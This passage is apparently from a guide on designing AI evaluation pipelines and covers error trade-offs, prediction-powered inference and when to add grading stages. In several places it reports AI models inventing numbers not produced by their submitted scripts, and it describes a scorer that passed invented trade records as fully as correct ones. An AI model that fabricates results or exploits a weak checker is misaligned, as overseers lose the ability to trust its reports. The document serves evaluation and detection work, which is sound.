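More runs would reduce the complex pipeline's total error but barely change the simple check's, which can never fall below 15. With four times as many runs, the complex pipeline's standard error would fall to 2.5, its total error to 4.7 and its error in the gap to 3.5, provided all of its standard error shrinks accordingly. It would need 25 times as many runs to match the simple check at ranking.

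An evaluator can also run the cheap check on every task and the full pipeline on a random sample, then combine the scores with prediction-powered inference, treating the full pipeline's scores as the labels. This can multiply the effective sample size by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. For PaperBench, the code-only and full scores correlated at 0.48, so the limit is about 1.3. Even with unlimited code-only scores, 100 full evaluations would give only about as much precision as 130 full evaluations alone.

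### A test for each added stage

An evaluator can decide stage by stage how complex a pipeline should be:

1. **Name the failure that the stage catches.** "Improves quality" is too vague to test. "Finds reports whose numbers don't come from the submitted script" is specific enough.
2. **Grade the same expert-labelled cases with and without the stage.** The cases must include examples of that failure and ordinary good work, in realistic proportions or with weights that restore them.
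3. **Keep the stage only if total error falls** for the claim that the evaluator wants to make.

In the farm task, suppose the pipeline has a bias of 8 points and a standard error of 2 with no extra stages, for a total error of 8.2. Rerunning each model's script on a clean machine catches invented numbers and reduces the bias to 3, but some runs crash for unrelated reasons, which raises the standard error to 3. Total error falls to 4.2, so the stage is worth keeping. Adding a second model to review the explanations reduces the bias further, to 2.5, but raises the standard error to 4. Total error rises to 4.7, so the evaluator should remove this second stage.

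Accuracy on individual cases isn't enough to decide whether to add a stage to the pipeline. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 8 of 100 outputs and wrongly fails another 8. It is right 84% of the time, and its average score is unbiased because the errors cancel. A new stage that catches 6 of the wrong passes raises accuracy to 90%, but the average score is now 6 points too low. The stage may still be worth adding if the evaluator needs the individual verdicts, for example to find dangerous runs. A stage that reviews earlier verdicts also has to correct more of them than it makes wrong.

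The comparison needs enough labels to detect the improvement. When both versions grade the same cases, only the changed verdicts show which version is more accurate. If a stage changes 12 verdicts, correcting 10 and spoiling 2, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A split of 7 to 5 would be no evidence of an improvement. With 16 wrong verdicts among 100 labelled cases, the estimate of bias has a standard error of about 4 points, so a stage that reduces bias by 2 points can easily appear to increase it.

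Testing changes to a pipeline one stage at a time can miss a pair that works only in combination. The original scorer of ComtradeBench, the test of downloading trade records, checked the form of a submission and not its contents. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues submitted invented records, which scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. Scoring the contents made no difference on its own, because the original scaffold still produced the same file for every model. Having the models do that work themselves was not enough either, because the old scorer missed many of their mistakes. The models' scores separated properly only after both changes. When two faults could hide each other, the evaluator should test all four combinations of the two changes.

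The same test applies to stages already in a pipeline, since better graders may make some of them unnecessary. Starace and colleagues tried merging the finest branches of a PaperBench rubric so that the grader judged whole groups of requirements in one call. On one submission this cut the cost of grading to a tenth and changed the score only slightly, but it worked badly in some other cases. RAND's single-rubric graders did better than most of the elaborate alternatives. A stage that helped with o3-mini may only add cost and noise with a stronger grader, so evaluators should repeat the comparison whenever they change the grader.
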